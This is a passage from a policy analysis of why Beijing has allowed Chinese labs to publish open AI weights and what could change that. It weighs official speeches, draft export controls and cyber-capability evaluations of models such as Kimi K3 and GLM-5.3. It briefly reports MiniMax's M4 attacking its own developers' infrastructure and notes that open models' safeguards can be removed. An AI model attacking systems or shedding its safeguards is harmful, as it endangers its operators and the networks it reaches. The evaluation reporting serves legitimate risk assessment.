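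Suspicion could make even that difficult. The former American officials in Chow's report support the dialogue partly because it gives Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Ministry of State Security officer who read this would have good reason to keep Chinese test results out of the talks.

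## How do analysts tell official rhetoric from actual policy?

The news site Semafor and Webster interpreted Xi's July 2026 Shanghai speech differently, although anyone could read it in Chinese or English. On the day of the speech, Semafor reported in *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) that Xi had vowed to challenge American dominance "through the release of open-source models". A month later, Webster argued that Xi had made no such choice and that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

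Specialists have several ways of working out how far a statement commits the government. All of them can mislead when used alone.

### Ranking texts by authority

The quickest check is to ask who issued a text and whether anyone has to obey it. The issuer's name is not always enough, because the same court's name can appear on texts that deserve different weight. In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI, and an official court journal published a summary of what the legal experts said. On 7 September the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on AI disputes, which MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026) describes as its first judicial guidelines on the subject. Judges can use the opinion, but not the summary of the discussion, to decide who is at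 fault, when a platform is liable and who has to prove what.

Ranking texts by authority is less helpful on model weights, because the most authoritative texts tend to be the vaguest. Xi has the most authority, but he gave open source only one line. The professors at the roundtable discussed which technologies companies should not publish, but their views are not binding. The October draft is a partial exception, since it has detailed thresholds and came with a registration order already in force.

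### Xi's line on open source and its history

Chinese officials reuse set phrases for years, so new wording is usually more significant than old wording. Analysts therefore check when a phrase first appeared and what has changed since.

In the official translation that Sheehan reproduces, Xi sees an opportunity for countries because AI is moving "from the digital world into the physical world". Encouraging open source is one of several things he wants them to do with it. Semafor instead reported that he urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open models. Many readers took Xi's line as a final choice in favour of open weights, which was understandable because Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 the day before. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, a commentary in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, lists the *Wall Street Journal* among those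 who thought he was endorsing open-source models.

Webster disputes the popular reading of the phrase. It comes from the 2017 plan, so Xi did not coin it in response to the current debate about model weights. In the speech, openness was the first of Xi's four views and control was the second. Webster recognises the pair as a version of the 2014 formula on development and security, so quoting only the first view leaves out half the formula. Xi also ended with a warning about loss of control.

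The Strategist reports that state media applied the phrase "open source and openness" to cloud computing and data sets, among other things, before ChatGPT, and that Xinhua applied it to AI chip design in March 2026. A statement from the chair of a high-level meeting at the same conference called open source an important path to inclusive AI. But it also asked governments to respect companies' "independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property, so a company that keeps its best model closed is also following the official line.

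Sheehan reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Unlike The Strategist, he accepts that the line clearly endorses open source. But he notes that Xi endorsed it in nearly the same words in 2023, so he calls the line a restatement of the status quo that should not change anyone's estimate very much. The Strategist also reports his view that open source gives the party too many political advantages to give up easily. Someone can expect the releases to continue and still consider this speech weak evidence that they will.

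Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance and contributed to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), gives the most enthusiastic specialist reading. She sees openness as central to all four of Xi's views and calls it a long-term commitment. But she also considers it "almost beside the point" whether future Chinese AI is released as open weights, because companies can share know-how and infrastructure in other ways. So even on her reading, Xi did not promise that open-weight releases would continue.

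The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) later provided a good test of the two readings. Its spokesperson gave Xinhua two main reasons for adding AI to the export catalogue in October: security, including keeping AI "always under human control", and encouraging "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", the formula from Xi's first view. The ministry used both halves of the July speech to justify a single set of export controls. That is roughly what Webster's reading would lead one to expect, but it would surprise someone who had relied on Semafor's.

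Analysts who track official phrases can also be too quick to dismiss old ones. Kendra Schaefer's reading of the speech implies that repeating an old line is a choice when people expect officials to drop it. An old phrase can also accompany quite different policies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that the balance between control and growth has moved in cycles since 2017, depending on how strong China's leaders think its technology and economy are. The phrase "development and security" changed little over that period.

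### Comparing foreign and domestic audiences

When officials tell foreigners one thing and their own people another, analysts usually trust the domestic version more, because officials at home have to act on it. On 8 July 2026, Xi addressed China's scientists. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes his tone as shifting from AI that "might go wrong" to AI that "is going wrong", and quotes a warning about an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". In his Shanghai speech nine days later, he compared AI to a fine steed and offered the world training places.

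Xi sounded more worried at home, but the difference is smaller than it looks, because he also raised risk early in the Shanghai speech and ended it by discussing loss of control over AI. He knows that foreigners read Xinhua, and Rebecca Arcesati pointed out in DigiChina's forum that he was addressing both domestic and foreign audiences in Shanghai. Only internal texts are truly domestic, and outsiders rarely see them.

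The comparison can still reveal arguments that rarely reach foreigners. In May 2025 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in the *People's Daily* that the industry should treat open and closed source as "two legs", which together would help the ecosystem develop and safeguard national security. Foreign developers mostly know Z.ai for its free models. The article shows that the party's main newspaper was willing to print a security argument for keeping some models closed, but Tang is a professor and businessman, so it does not show what the government wants.

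### Checking which ministry holds the power

A statement matters more when it comes from the body that can enforce it. MOFCOM's part in the summer talks attracted so much attention because that ministry can license transfers. The foreign ministry cannot, so its promises of openness matter less.

Which ministry leads may also indicate the motive. In July Arcesati could not tell whether the talk of controls came from real concern about AI behaving badly or from growing worry about technology leaking abroad. MOFCOM's leading role suggests the worry is leaks, because it handles technology transfer. But its spokesperson also spoke at length about malicious code and attacks on infrastructure, which are closer to the security bodies' concerns.

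A ministry with legal power may also be carrying out someone else's decision. MOFCOM said in its October announcement that it and the science ministry were consulting the public "with approval" (经批准), but it did not say who gave the approval. The State Council is a reasonable guess, and other ministries may have commented before it agreed. An analyst can learn from the signature on a rule whom a company must deal with, but much less about who asked for the rule.

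### Checking words against releases

Companies' model releases are harder to fake than speeches, but the reasons for them are difficult to establish. Alibaba sold the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API and kept Qwen 3.7 closed. Then, on 19 July, two days after Xi spoke, it said it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8. The Strategist says this was probably because of Xi's call for openness. Webster emphasizes money, noting that Alibaba, like Moonshot, was now asking for a share of the revenue that other companies earn by hosting its model.

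The timing of the release supports The Strategist, and its terms support Webster. Both could easily be right if the speech made openness attractive and the revenue share made it affordable. The release shows that the government let Alibaba publish, but not whether Alibaba would have done so without the speech.

Release trends can also change quickly. In April, ChinaTalk noticed that some Chinese laboratories had begun withholding the weights of their newest models, and concluded that they could no longer afford to train expensive models and give them away. By late July, both Z.ai and Moonshot had published the weights of very large models. The economic argument may still prove correct in the long run, but anyone who took the spring's closed models as a new government policy would have been wrong within three months.

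### Weighing anonymous reports

Reuters based its July story about closed meetings on three unnamed sources. The version in The Straits Times gives the number of sources for each claim, and some of the claims have since held up better than others.

| Claim in the July report | People behind it | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Officials met companies about limiting foreign access to top models | Three | The October draft confirms that MOFCOM was preparing controls |
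| The talks covered both closed and more open models | Two | The draft covers large models generally, with easier terms for open-sourcing |
| Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Mythos | Two | The minister of state security named it as a danger in September |
| Leaking or stealing AI technology might become a national security offence | One | The draft does not settle it, since an export catalogue would not create an offence |
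| The state might restrict who can fund AI start-ups | One | The draft does not settle this either |

Reuters did well on the claims that can be checked, but counting sources has limits. Three people who sat in the same room, or heard about the meeting from the same colleague, are not three independent witnesses. Sources may also have motives for talking to a reporter. A manager who dislikes the proposed limits could hope that publicity will make officials hesitate, and an official could want to see how companies and markets react.

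Readers also tend to lose track of how many sources support a claim. Cheung and Wang wrote in August that officials at the meetings "raised the idea" of the new offence. They cite Reuters but leave out that this came from only one person.

### How a professor's proposal became Beijing's plan

Reuters said in July that it could not learn how any new restrictions would work. It described the court's roundtable instead, and the way people repeated that passage shows how a proposal can gain authority.

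The proposal came from Chen Bing, a professor at Nankai University. According to Cheung and Wang, Chen suggested three tiers. Companies would make a regulatory filing for basic, general-purpose open-source technology. Strategic and frontier technology would face substantive export controls and a security assessment. Companies would normally have to keep core technology that matters for national security closed, with at most a narrow, tightly supervised exception.

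Reuters attributed a similar scheme to "participants" in the roundtable, citing the summary in the court's journal. It wrote that the most sensitive frontier models would be "barred from public release or restricted to domestic use". This is a little more specific than Chen's "core technology", perhaps because another participant had said something similar, or because a reporter was shortening a long Chinese text. Reuters was careful to present the scheme only as a possible hint and did not attribute it to MOFCOM. None of its three anonymous sources connected the tiers with the talks.

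Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026), a short article for people who build AI products, does not keep the roundtable's proposal separate from the government's talks. It correctly notes that nothing has been decided and that the tiers are "one unofficial proposal". But the same sentence presents the options in the government's talks as running from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, which are the bottom and top tiers of the roundtable scheme. A reader would conclude that Chinese officials had proposed a domestic-only tier, which Reuters never reported. The article's advice to keep a backup supplier in case a Chinese model becomes unavailable is still sensible.

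On 27 July CCTV's account Yuyuan Tantian explained the logic of tiers to a national audience. This is the best evidence that officials were sympathetic to the idea, because the account is very unlikely to have promoted it if senior officials had already rejected it. But state media also explain ideas that the government is still considering, and some of those are never adopted.

In August the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, published an article by Cheung and Wang. Its summary opens with the claim that Beijing "is converging on" tiered governance. Cheung and Wang conclude more cautiously that for now the system "remains a conversation among legal scholars and in the Party's mouthpiece", though it appears to be gaining support. The conclusion is the better guide because it matches their evidence. Someone who reads only the summary will believe that the government is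 close to a decision. The summary also describes basic models as "released freely", whereas Chen wanted companies to file them with a regulator.

Agreement that there should be tiers means rather little in China. Officials promised "categorized and tiered management" of AI in the July 2025 action plan, and scholars such as Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have argued for tiered rules on open models for years. The dispute is about which models belong in which tier and how each tier should be treated. The October draft allows a comparison on both points.

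| Level | Chen Bing's proposal, May 2026 | Draft catalogue, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | A regulatory filing | Free to export |
| Frontier models | Substantive export controls and a security assessment | A licence, which is automatic if the company open-sources the model |
| Top level | No open-sourcing in principle | A ban on export |
| What belongs at the top | Core technology bearing on national security | Models trained on the most sensitive data, agents for defence and similar uses, tools that generate malicious code |

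Cheung and Wang were right that controls with several levels were coming, but the draft treats frontier models very differently from Chen's scheme. Chen's would require Moonshot to pass a security assessment before publishing a successor to Kimi K3, whereas under the draft Moonshot would apply for an automatic licence and upload the file. A model would not reach the top level merely by being the strongest general-purpose model in China. According to Global Times, the bans on models and agents depend on the data a model was trained on and the work an agent does.

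The catalogue already had a prohibited list and a restricted list, so the draft would have had three levels even without the roundtable. The shared number of levels therefore doesn't show that MOFCOM borrowed from Chen either.

Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, wants to go further than Chen. In research that Cheung and Wang describe, Huang proposes a negative list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, and any whose parameters could be used to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, the second test would cover most of the models Chinese laboratories are famous for, because any model that is good at reading code will find some vulnerabilities.

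A major project of the National Social Science Fund supported Huang's research, which recommends a ban, but the fund pays for a great deal of academic work, and a grant does not turn the results into policy. The October draft is much milder on the same subject. It would put AI tools for finding vulnerabilities on the restricted list, and MOFCOM's promise of automatic licences for open-sourcing seems to cover them.

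### What a release that nobody stopped can show

Webster also considers what the government has not done. It can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or otherwise, but it did not stop the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. He concludes that officials in Beijing did not see the open distribution of these models as an unacceptable risk.

This follows only if officials could have acted, knew roughly what the models could do, and could agree on a response before the upload. If either of the last two conditions fails, the weights go online whatever anyone in the government thinks of them, because no published rule in July required a company to get permission.

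The releases may have gone ahead because nobody had ruled on them. Webster himself argues that the government has not yet worked out how to balance openness and control. In that case, his sentence would be true only in the narrow sense that officials who had formed no view of the risk had not found it unacceptable. It would not mean that they had examined Kimi K3 and approved it.

Ministries may also have disagreed. Suppose the Ministry of State Security (MSS) had wanted to stop Kimi K3, while the economic ministries wanted to keep it available as China's best advertisement abroad. Moonshot could upload the model as long as no senior official had settled the dispute. The release would then mean either that the economic ministries had won or that the dispute was unresolved, and an outsider could not distinguish either case from one in which no ministry objected.

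Chinese officials may also have lacked information about Kimi K3's hacking ability. China's tests for launching a chatbot do not measure it, and the model's weights were published only eleven days after its launch. Some of the best public evidence about the model's behaviour comes from an American and British government analysis, quoted by Webster, which found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits. Chinese officials may have had their own tests by then, or they may have learned this from the analysis.

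Finally, officials may have applied pressure that left no trace, for example by asking for a delay or a weaker version of a model. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, who attended the Shanghai conference, offers some testimony against this. In his contribution to Graylin and colleagues, he reports that laboratory leaders said the government was not pressing them to close their weights and described Alibaba's closed models as a business decision. But the leaders were talking to a visitor from an American institution about ten days after Reuters had revealed the closed meetings, and a manager who had received a quiet request would have good reason not to mention it.

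Graylin noticed the conflict with the Reuters story and offered three explanations. The laboratories might not yet have known of the plans, the policy might be contested inside the government, or officials might be considering something narrower than a general move to closed weights. The third has looked most likely since October, because the draft makes it harder to sell unpublished weights to a foreign company while barely affecting open releases. If that was already the plan in July, both the laboratory leaders' statements and the Reuters story were accurate.

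GLM-5.3 is a better test of Webster's inference than the models he names. Z.ai held back its weights for two weeks in August because of the model's hacking skills. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 carried out a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. The American government's testing centre judged GLM-5.3 the best at cyber tasks among the open-weight models it had evaluated, and about four months behind the American frontier.

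Before GLM-5.3's release, the company had published a warning on the subject that worried officials most, and they had two weeks to intervene. The weights still appeared on time. In July Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego quoted by Shen (2026), had said that China might find open models too dangerous to release as they approached the risks of Mythos. GLM-5.3 had come close by Anthropic's measure, and the state did not visibly intervene. Officials could hardly have missed the release, so ignorance is a poor explanation. Disagreement is harder to rule out, because two weeks is not long for several ministries to settle an argument.

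Webster cautions that asking why Beijing has not banned open weights assumes that a ban was likely. He recalls a professor who made a similar point about American scholars who kept asking why China had not become a democracy. If no ministry ever seriously considered stopping Kimi K3, its release does not show how much risk the government will accept.

### What the security bodies have said about particular releases

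No Chinese security body has publicly supported or opposed the release of any particular Chinese model's weights, so their views on making Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 available for download are unknown.

The closest evidence is indirect. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, did not mention Chinese weights in his signed article on AI dangers. The CAC's journal described with approval how Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in, but this was weeks after the model's release, and praise for one use of a model is not a ruling on its publication. The CAC also clears chatbots for the Chinese public, which shows that it accepted their answers.

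Anonymously sourced reports do not supply the missing evidence. Two sources told Reuters that "Chinese authorities" feared Mythos, an American model, but Reuters did not identify which authorities. It reported that officials from the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the state planner attended the meetings, and neither is a security body.

The government has defended one open model by name, but in a trade dispute about how it was trained. After American officials threatened sanctions over claims that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling American models, MOFCOM rejected the accusation and argued that companies in both countries widely practise distillation. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States* (2026) calls this the Chinese government's first direct response. MOFCOM was protecting a company, so we cannot infer from its statement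 whether the MSS approved of the weights being online.

Analysts can also check which agencies signed a rule. The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security both signed the 2023 measures on generative AI, but only MOFCOM and the science ministry signed the October announcement on sending model weights abroad. The security bodies may well have commented on the announcement in draft.

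## Why has Beijing allowed open weights so far, and what could change that?

The Chinese government has not explained why it let companies publish models as strong as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so analysts infer its reasons from what China gains. They point to China's shortage of computing power, the state's need for models it can run without a supplier, and influence abroad. Webster adds that the models were not yet dangerous enough for officials to give up these benefits. Judging by test results, this last claim has become harder to defend since August 2026.

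### Too few chips

Cheung and Wang see open weights as a deliberate response to the shortage of computing power. They cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who thinks the shortage puts China two years behind the United States, and Tang Jie of Z.ai, who said in January that the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed at all.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, cites an estimate that four American companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. Bank of America put the Chinese figure much higher, at up to $98 billion. In Luong's comparison of the largest training runs of 2025, xAI used about 33 times as much computation for Grok 4 as Alibaba did for Qwen3-Max. Alibaba's run was well below the 10²⁶ operations at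 which China's draft export catalogue would require a licence.

A laboratory with few chips has to divide them between serving customers and training its next model. If it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own hardware, which can free some of the laboratory's chips for training. Outside developers also improve the model, and the laboratory can use what they learn. Luong describes a loop in which wider use and better models reinforce each other.

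Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers, who can use them to tune their hardware and software to a model. Liang says it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, but that Chinese products are quickly eroding the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA, the software that ties developers to its chips.

MiniMax, for example, reports that at 100 tokens a second, its M4 model on Huawei's 950DT has three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, although the Huawei chip has half the memory and 13 percent of the computing power. *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the model, cautions that this result applies to particular models under particular conditions and does not show that Chinese chips are better in general. The example also weakens the argument for publishing weights, because MiniMax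 adapted M4 to Huawei's chips before releasing it. A laboratory and a chipmaker can do this work in private, though publication lets every other chipmaker do it too.

The chip shortage may explain why the policy has lasted, but it can't explain how it began, because Chinese planners were already promoting "open source and openness" in 2017, five years before the broad American chip controls of October 2022. Luong leaves open whether China prefers openness or has adapted to necessity, which seems wiser than calling the whole policy deliberate.

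The October draft does fit this explanation. According to Stan, it lists AI chip design and the high-speed links inside large computing clusters alongside the largest models. The ministries would control technology that China is short of, while promising automatic licences to companies that publish weights.

### The security case for open weights

An organisation that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the model, and can lose access whenever the owner chooses. Cheung and Wang, drawing on Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, explain that a Chinese closed model solves the first two problems but not the third. A ministry, bank or army unit that has the weights can run the model on computers with no internet connection and adapt it using classified data.

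This is a security argument for openness, so the economic ministries and security bodies do not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of open models. The danger of losing access became more concrete in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off its two best models for everyone after an American order about foreign users.

The security case explains why Chinese organisations need the weights, but not why a company should release them to the whole world. The army could get weights from Alibaba under a private contract. Public release is more useful to a small bank or county hospital, which has little bargaining power and may not want to negotiate. The state could still meet most of these needs by limiting the best weights to approved Chinese users. The security case therefore supports open weights today, but would also be compatible with a ban on publishing them abroad.

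Luong's argument about industry has the same limit. Factories, warehouses and robots that run cheap open models produce data about real work, which companies can use to build better systems. Beijing officially classes data as a factor of production and lets companies record it as an asset on their balance sheets. American chip controls do little to slow this process. But most of it takes place inside China and would continue even if foreigners could no longer download the newest models.

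### Customers and influence abroad

The benefits abroad depend on foreigners getting the weights. In January 2026, according to Luong, Kimi K2.5 cost about a quarter as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and had the same score on a general index of capability. Companies that can choose between them have a strong reason to try the Chinese model, and those that already use Alibaba's Qwen may later buy Alibaba's cloud services. Webster adds that open releases bring start-ups attention from investors and possible recruits, and that cheap Chinese models undercut the high prices of American companies, whose government is trying to hold China back.

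Cheung and Wang point out that Washington has had no good legal tool to stop the spread of Chinese open models. A January 2025 US rule would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it before it took effect. A Chinese company could therefore upload a model to an American website and make it available worldwide. By July 2026, however, discussion in Washington had shifted towards banning open models by country of origin. If the United States and its allies did this, Chinese companies would lose some of their most profitable customers and earn less from releasing open models.

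Lawfare compares the strategy to China's earlier telecom exports. Chinese companies sold subsidised network equipment to enter foreign markets, and Ethiopia later needed years, and a rival Chinese supplier, to regain its bargaining position. Free models could create a similar but probably weaker dependence, because a developer can switch models more easily than a country can replace a telephone network, and can keep a downloaded model forever.

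### Were the released models too weak to worry about?

Webster concludes from the releases that officials did not find the risk unacceptable. A senior engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang a more specific reason, arguing that most people lack the computing power to use the strongest open models on a scale that would threaten China, and that the one country that has it, the United States, already has better models.

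The best public test of Kimi K3 is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested two skills. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published it on 23 July, four days before Moonshot uploaded the weights.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites, into a working attack. Models get partial credit for steps such as crashing the program. The highest step is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall and GLM-5.2 24 percent, but Kimi K3 never reached the highest step.

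In "The Last Ones", the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It starts with a foothold inside and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |
| Average progress through the company network | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
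| Complete attacks on the network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 attempts |

Kimi K3 was therefore far behind the best closed models, but it was still dangerous. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from its one complete attack that it can break into small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. Its safeguards did not block the attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack would be harder. The testers ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They also switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability.

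AISI used a different method in its earlier study of the gap between open and closed models. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and ran each model through the simulated company network ten times. The short tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years of experience. For each result, AISI found a closed model that had done about as well and counted the months between the two models' releases.

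On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. CAISI found the same match in its own assessment. On the network, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model in hacking even when it was new. The estimate of four to seven months therefore applies to the best Chinese open model of June 2026 and understates how far behind some of the others were.

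AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. In August, four months after Mythos Preview, Z.ai announced an open model, GLM-5.3. On one test, Anthropic's run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced almost as many complete exploits as Mythos Preview.

Webster asked on 17 August whether Chinese officials would accept the spread of a model as capable as Mythos. Less than two weeks later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, and nobody in the government visibly objected. ExploitBench covers only part of what made Mythos alarming. Its testers tell the model where the flaw is, while Mythos became famous for finding flaws nobody knew about. Still, if Chinese officials have a limit for hacking ability, it is probably higher than many observers expected in July.

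The Zhipu engineer's point about computing power is also weaker than it looks, because an attacker can rent the hardware. AISI put the cost of one long run on the simulated network at 46 dollars for GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars for V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Kimi K3 is larger and may well cost more. But even at ten times the price of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3's ten attempts, one of which succeeded, would cost less than 5,000 dollars in total.

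### What MiniMax's findings change

MiniMax's tests of M4 suggest that the most capable Chinese models have advanced further still. M4 attacked the company's own infrastructure on a real network rather than a simulated one. Ma's account omits the number of attempts, the help M4 had and how well MiniMax had defended the network, so nobody can place the result on AISI's scale.

MiniMax's codebreaking results are easier to check and harder to exaggerate, because an attack either works or fails. MiniMax tested its unreleased internal model, MIM, on encryption schemes that had no known practical attack. One was Waterfall-256, a method for giving every file a short fingerprint, which its designers had entered in an American standards competition. MIM found different inputs with the same fingerprint in 0.045 seconds on a single processor core. On another scheme, LOCKER, it shrank the main calculation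 from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes and recovered the secret in two seconds. But breaking experimental codes takes different skills from breaking into a network.

MiniMax also admits that M4 is well behind the best foreign models, according to Antipov. A Chinese model can therefore trail the frontier and still be dangerous enough to worry its own maker, so the number of months it trails by is a poor guide to whether releasing it is safe. The frontier has moved so fast that a model a few months behind it in December can do things no public model could do a year earlier.

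If Webster's explanation is right, officials should be more worried about M4 than about Kimi K3. But the first limits on M4 came from MiniMax, and it is unclear whether officials asked for them.

### An attack on Chinese systems

If someone used a Chinese open model to attack a Chinese hospital or power company, it would embarrass those who had defended the model's release. Chen Yixin's article on the dangers of AI included no example of such an attack, though he feared automated hacking in general.

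Webster thinks this trigger is possible but less automatic than it seems. China was already very vulnerable to American sabotage and espionage, so a better open model changes the kind of threat more than its size. A dangerous attacker also needs skill, computing power and a reason to attack China. For the trigger to work, officials would have to believe that some group had all of these and lacked only a better open model.

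This is convincing for foreign intelligence services, which have other tools, but less so for criminals, because a good model can replace some of the skill they lack. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models did the hacking with their safeguards turned off. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expects open models to be capable of the same soon, and cites research from May showing that people can remove an open model's safeguards quickly and easily.

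Webster suggests that if a Chinese model caused a catastrophe abroad, China could face accusations like those over Covid, whether or not they were fair. Beijing values open models partly for the goodwill they bring, so a disaster that brought blame instead could change its position faster than a slow rise in ordinary crime. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Webster cites, thinks a major incident could lead officials to stop open releases of the most advanced models without ending all open releases.

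### Biological misuse

Webster also considers a case in which someone uses a language model to help design a new pathogen. Even a laboratory demonstration might frighten leaders into acting. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. This reflects the model's caution rather than its ability, since a model can answer a dangerous question badly.

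Chinese officials could respond without banning publication. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests, and Webster thinks officials could decide that this is enough. But AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse. Leaving out the data is the stronger measure for open models, though a user could still add the missing material later. If officials came to take the biological risk seriously, they would have a better case for stopping a release than they do with hacking, because defenders also need hacking tools, while very few people need instructions for making a pathogen.

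### A Chinese lead, and rivals who copy

Two reasons for tolerating open weights depend on China being behind, and would not apply to a Chinese model that was the best in the world. The Zhipu engineer argues that a release gives the United States nothing it lacks. Webster argues that Americans will probably encounter new dangers first, so Chinese officials can watch what goes wrong, study the American response and block the next release if necessary.

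Estimates differ on how close that is. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported in June that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, put the American lead at six to nine months, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased it. Others told Axios that good test scores do not make up for a lack of advanced chips. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, thought Chinese laboratories might have very good models that they had not released. MiniMax does keep a model for internal use, though it does not claim that the model leads the world.

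Rivals already learn from Chinese models. Luong notes that DeepSeek helped popularise two techniques now standard in leading models: using only the relevant parts of a large model for each piece of text, and having the model reason step by step before it answers. China loses little from this while it is catching up, and its companies gain reputation. If it took the lead, however, rivals could copy its published models, and it would be giving away its advantage. Chinese policy has also tended to tighten when the leadership felt confident about the country's technology and economy, as Singer and Sheehan found, so success could bring restrictions sooner than failure would.

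Companies may also close their models before the state acts, to protect their business from copying. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from a government restriction.

### Dissent at home

Webster gives three main reasons to doubt the common expectation that the party will restrict open models once dissidents can use them to evade censorship and organise a revolt. To reach many people in China, a dissident has to use platforms that verify users' identities and monitor what they do. The models have some political discipline built in. And running the best ones privately can take hardware worth millions of dollars. If discontent were too widespread for the police to contain, the party would be in danger with or without AI.

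The point about platforms is the strongest. A dissident abroad could rent hardware and retrain a model to weaken its political discipline, but that would not give them an audience in China. Chen Yixin put AI-written political rumours first on his list of dangers, so the Ministry of State Security may worry about this more than Webster does. But older open models can already write rumours very well, and nobody can recall them, so a ban on the next Kimi would make little difference. That is a better reason to discount this trigger than officials' confidence.

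### Two forecasts

*Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, predicts that Beijing will find it increasingly hard to have both openness and security as Chinese companies catch up with the best American models. It warns that officials cannot yet measure dangerous abilities reliably. If they set the threshold for release in the wrong place, a model that passes will spread across the world, and they will not be able to correct the mistake. The evidence on Kimi K3 supports the concern about measurement, since the model's overall hacking score in the joint assessment rests on a single benchmark.

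Uren went further in July, writing that the "golden age" of highly capable open models was ending. Mark Witzke's warning that month about models like Mythos, reported by Shen, also suggests this. By October, CNAS had described the draft export controls as a sign of a possible shift away from open weights.

Other analysts emphasize reasons for the policy to last. Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to keep supporting open weights and to handle the remaining risk with different rules for different levels of model. Luong sees openness as part of an industrial strategy that grows stronger with use. Xiao, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, argues that China has an interest in an open international environment for AI, even as foreign controls push it to build its own. Webster, whose view falls between the two groups, expects officials to stop a release only when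 the risk outweighs the benefits and they cannot reduce it another way.

| Event in 2026 | Fits the forecast of growing conflict | Fits the forecast that openness will last |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July | Reports of planned controls came just before the release | Moonshot published the full weights |
| GLM-5.3, August | Z.ai delayed the weights because of hacking | It published them two weeks later |
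| Draft export catalogue, October | The strongest models would need a licence | The licence is automatic for open-sourcing |
| DeepSeek's risk policy, December | Some models may never become public | The company says it remains committed to open weights |
| MiniMax M4, December | The company held back the weights and some abilities | It promises the weights within weeks |

Uren's prediction has failed so far if he meant that releases would stop within months. It looks better as a prediction that companies would delay their best models or release them only in part. Those who expect openness to last were right that releases would continue, but few of them foresaw how soon companies would limit themselves.

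The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Beijing can keep nearly all the benefits of openness, including customers abroad and help for its chipmakers, while companies withhold a few models that are unusually good at hacking or biology. Delays, weakened versions and quiet requests would all preserve more of those benefits than a general ban. This will be harder if the ability that makes a model dangerous also makes it popular. A model that writes excellent code is likely to be good at finding flaws in code, so a company may not be able to remove the hacking skill without making the model much worse at coding.

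The final export catalogue will be an early test of both forecasts. If MOFCOM keeps the automatic licence for open-sourcing after seeing what GLM-5.3 and M4 can do, that will be the best evidence yet for those who think openness is still worthwhile. If it removes the licence or adds a test of hacking ability, CNAS will have been right about the direction of policy, though the ministry could still approve most models.
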